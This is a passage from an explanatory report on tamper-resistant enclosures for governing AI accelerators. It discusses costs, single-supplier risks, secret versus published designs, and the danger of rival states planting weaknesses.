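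Ansari adds that a small number of governments can currently insist on changes to the hardware because few companies can make advanced chips. That opportunity will shrink if more countries learn to make them, perhaps in about the time it takes to develop and deploy the protection.

Owners may pay for some of the work anyway. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect their models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already requires systems that process the most sensitive models to be kept in shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. An owner who buys a closed metal rack for shielding would pay less to add tamper sensors than one who starts with an open rack.

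### Few suppliers and secret designs

A security module that depends on one source of parts can become unavailable. In October 2016, according to Prickett Morgan, only 200 of the older IBM cards were left worldwide because IBM could no longer get their cryptographic chips. The replacement apparently did not work in older machines, so customers hurried to buy the remaining stock. If an enclosure for governed accelerators ran short in the same way, owners could neither repair their devices nor install new ones under the agreement. To guard against this, the parties would need a second supplier or a large stock of parts, and both add to the cost.

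A state might also distrust the only supplier. If the supplier keeps the design secret, as the makers of today's Level 4 devices largely do, buyers cannot check it for a deliberate weakness. HashiCorp advertises the Private Machines server as keeping data out of reach "even with physical access and even when compelled", but a rival state could not rely on that claim. Staat and colleagues found that the documents for another commercial module described little more than a hard metal enclosure, a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys.

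Manufacturers keep their designs secret because physical protection generally favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so a published design can save an attacker months of work. Governments may also know more than they reveal. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of American projects with more advanced defences, and suggest that people with access to classified research could better judge what is possible. But a government could hardly share that research with the state whose chips it wants to inspect.

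The history of the IBM 4758 supports publishing the details of a design. Its designers described the hardware and software in detail, yet Anderson's group at Cambridge found no physical attack in five years. *Tamper Resistance* also mentions manufacturers who gave the group their competitors' products to break, so a product can be tested without its maker's consent. A buyer has more reason to trust a design that has survived outside testing than one that nobody outside the company has examined.

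Involving rival states in the design also creates a risk. Petrie and Aarne warn that one of them could make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack that only its own experts know about. Other states could examine the drawings and cut open random samples, but they might miss a weakness that depends on a small change in a material. They could reduce the risk by combining barriers from different suppliers, but this would require a second enclosure and cause more false alarms.

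It would probably be safest to publish the design and keep secret only what differs between devices, such as the key, the fingerprint and the random layout of the tracks. An attacker who had read every drawing would still have to defeat each device separately. Designers would have to assume that attackers know everything except these secrets, which may require a more expensive barrier than one that relies on secrecy.
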